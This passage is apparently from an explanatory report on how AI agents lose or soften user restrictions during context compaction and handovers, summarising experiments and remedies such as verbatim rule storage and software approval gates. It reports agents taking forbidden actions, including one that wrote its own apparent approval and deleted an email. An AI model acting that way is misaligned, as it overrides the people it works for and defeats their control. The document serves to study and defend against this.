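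These results are reassuring for a single afternoon of programming, but much less so for a continuous watch, which lasts long enough for rare situations to arise. If a situation that calls for the restriction has a 1% chance of arising each day, there is a 97% chance of at least one within a year. By then the agent may have compacted its history hundreds of times, so the restriction is most likely to be missing when it is finally needed.

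### Restrictions that turn into advice

A restriction can also stay in the record without the next agent treating it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks with three roles. In one task, a reviewer notices that a document must not leave the company because security approval is missing. A writer then prepares a handover, and a third agent acts on it without seeing the company's policy. In one handover, the writer mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The third agent acknowledged that approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

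The reviewer correctly identified the restriction in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. The researchers varied how the restriction reached the third agent, and in a control they passed the reviewer's finding on directly.

| How the restriction reached the third agent | Weakened or missing | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Handover left the approval for somebody later to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
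| Summary after several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summary in a format designed to keep the key facts | 27.8% | 0% |

In the control, the agents obeyed a clear restriction, so the fault lay in the handovers. The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice, because the researchers designed several of the handovers to make the restriction harder to preserve and told the third agent not to let a mere caveat stop it. The "weakened or missing" column includes restrictions that lost essential details as well as those with softer wording.

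In a later experiment, agents working from weakened, unrepaired handovers chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding the name of the missing approval reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit instruction to stop reduced it to zero. A handover should therefore state the prohibition as well as the reason for it. A hurried reader may take "Security approval outstanding" for a detail to tidy up later, because it only states a fact about the document.

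A softened restriction is harder to catch than an omitted one. A checker that searches the summary for "approval" will still find it, and a successor reading the summary has no reason to suspect that the original was stricter. Restrictions in human logs could be softened in the same way, and this may have happened at Sellafield.

### Keeping the restriction out of the summary

Telling the summariser to keep every restriction works poorly. In Wang and colleagues' chat records, this instruction raised the share of restrictions that survived from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. Better remedies avoid relying on the summariser to preserve the restriction or add a check before the agent acts.

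| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the restriction once after compaction (Wang and colleagues) | Inbox sessions with deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Copy it word for word after every compaction (Chen) | Runs that broke the rule | 30% | 0% |
| Extract restrictions into a separate list (Wang and colleagues) | Correct choices between two answers | 54% | 93–96% |
| Tell the agent to check for authorisation (Sun and colleagues) | Forbidden actions | 85.2% | 0–1.6% |

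In Chen's method, software keeps the exact text of each rule in a protected store and puts it back after every compaction. The text took up only about 47 tokens. Agents did not become too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the rule in an ordinary full history. Copying the exact text also prevents a firm rule from being reworded as a tentative one.

The inbox experiment was less successful, probably because the reminder appeared only once, in the first message after compaction, and the agent then worked through much more email. The summary may also have contradicted the reminder by describing the job as deletion. In one session the agent wrote what looked like its own approval and deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Keeping a restriction in the context makes violations less likely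 but not impossible.

Copying a rule verbatim requires somebody to mark it as a rule first. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the system attaches to every summary. The model caught 93% of the instructions on average. It did worst on restrictions on actions, such as rules against deleting or sending things, catching 88% of them. It also rewrites each instruction as a single sentence, which could soften it, but it does so once rather than at every compaction.

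The list has two gaps for a relay. It covers only what users say, but restrictions on a watch may also come from a document, a sensor system or an earlier agent. Chen found that compaction also eroded rules that had reached the agent through stored memory or a tool. The second gap is that the method adds instructions with no described step for removing them. A ban on food has to end when the surgeon has visited, so each entry needs to record who can lift it and how, just as a permit to work stays open until someone signs it off.

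A simpler option for restrictions that developers know about from the start is to put them in the system prompt. When Chen put the rule there, violations did not increase, because the software did not compact the system prompt. This suits a permanent company policy better than a restriction that somebody imposes partway through the work.

Sun and colleagues instead left the weakened handovers unchanged and told the agent to look for authorisation before acting, or showed it the result of a permission lookup. Forbidden actions almost disappeared, but 95% of the handovers were still defective, so any later agent without the same instruction would inherit the problem. The checks are also text that the model reads, and it could ignore them as it can any other text.

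### Approval outside the model

A stricter approach is to enforce approval in software that the agent can't change. In Wang and colleagues' inbox, the delete tool worked whenever the agent called it. It could instead have blocked every call until the user pressed a button, regardless of what the summary contained. None of these experiments tested such a gate, so the case for it rests on its design. A properly built gate stops the forbidden action even if the agent has forgotten the restriction.

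The gate resembles a valve crew's own padlock, which Piper Alpha lacked, but software can enforce conditions that a padlock can't. For example, a control program could reject any change to a flow rate until the supervisor has acknowledged a message about it.

A safeguard has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent was running commands on her computer, so a confirmation button in one email program might have made no difference. Read-only access to her mail would have been safer, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete.

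Many restrictions are too vague for software to enforce. Software can block a deletion, but it can't easily tell whether a message to a client reveals too much or whether the supervisor would want to hear about a slight change in pressure. Those restrictions still have to reach the model as text, preferably word for word. A software gate also needs somebody to set it up before the restricted action comes up, and to open it again afterwards. If requests for approval become a nuisance, the person who handles them may start approving them without reading them.
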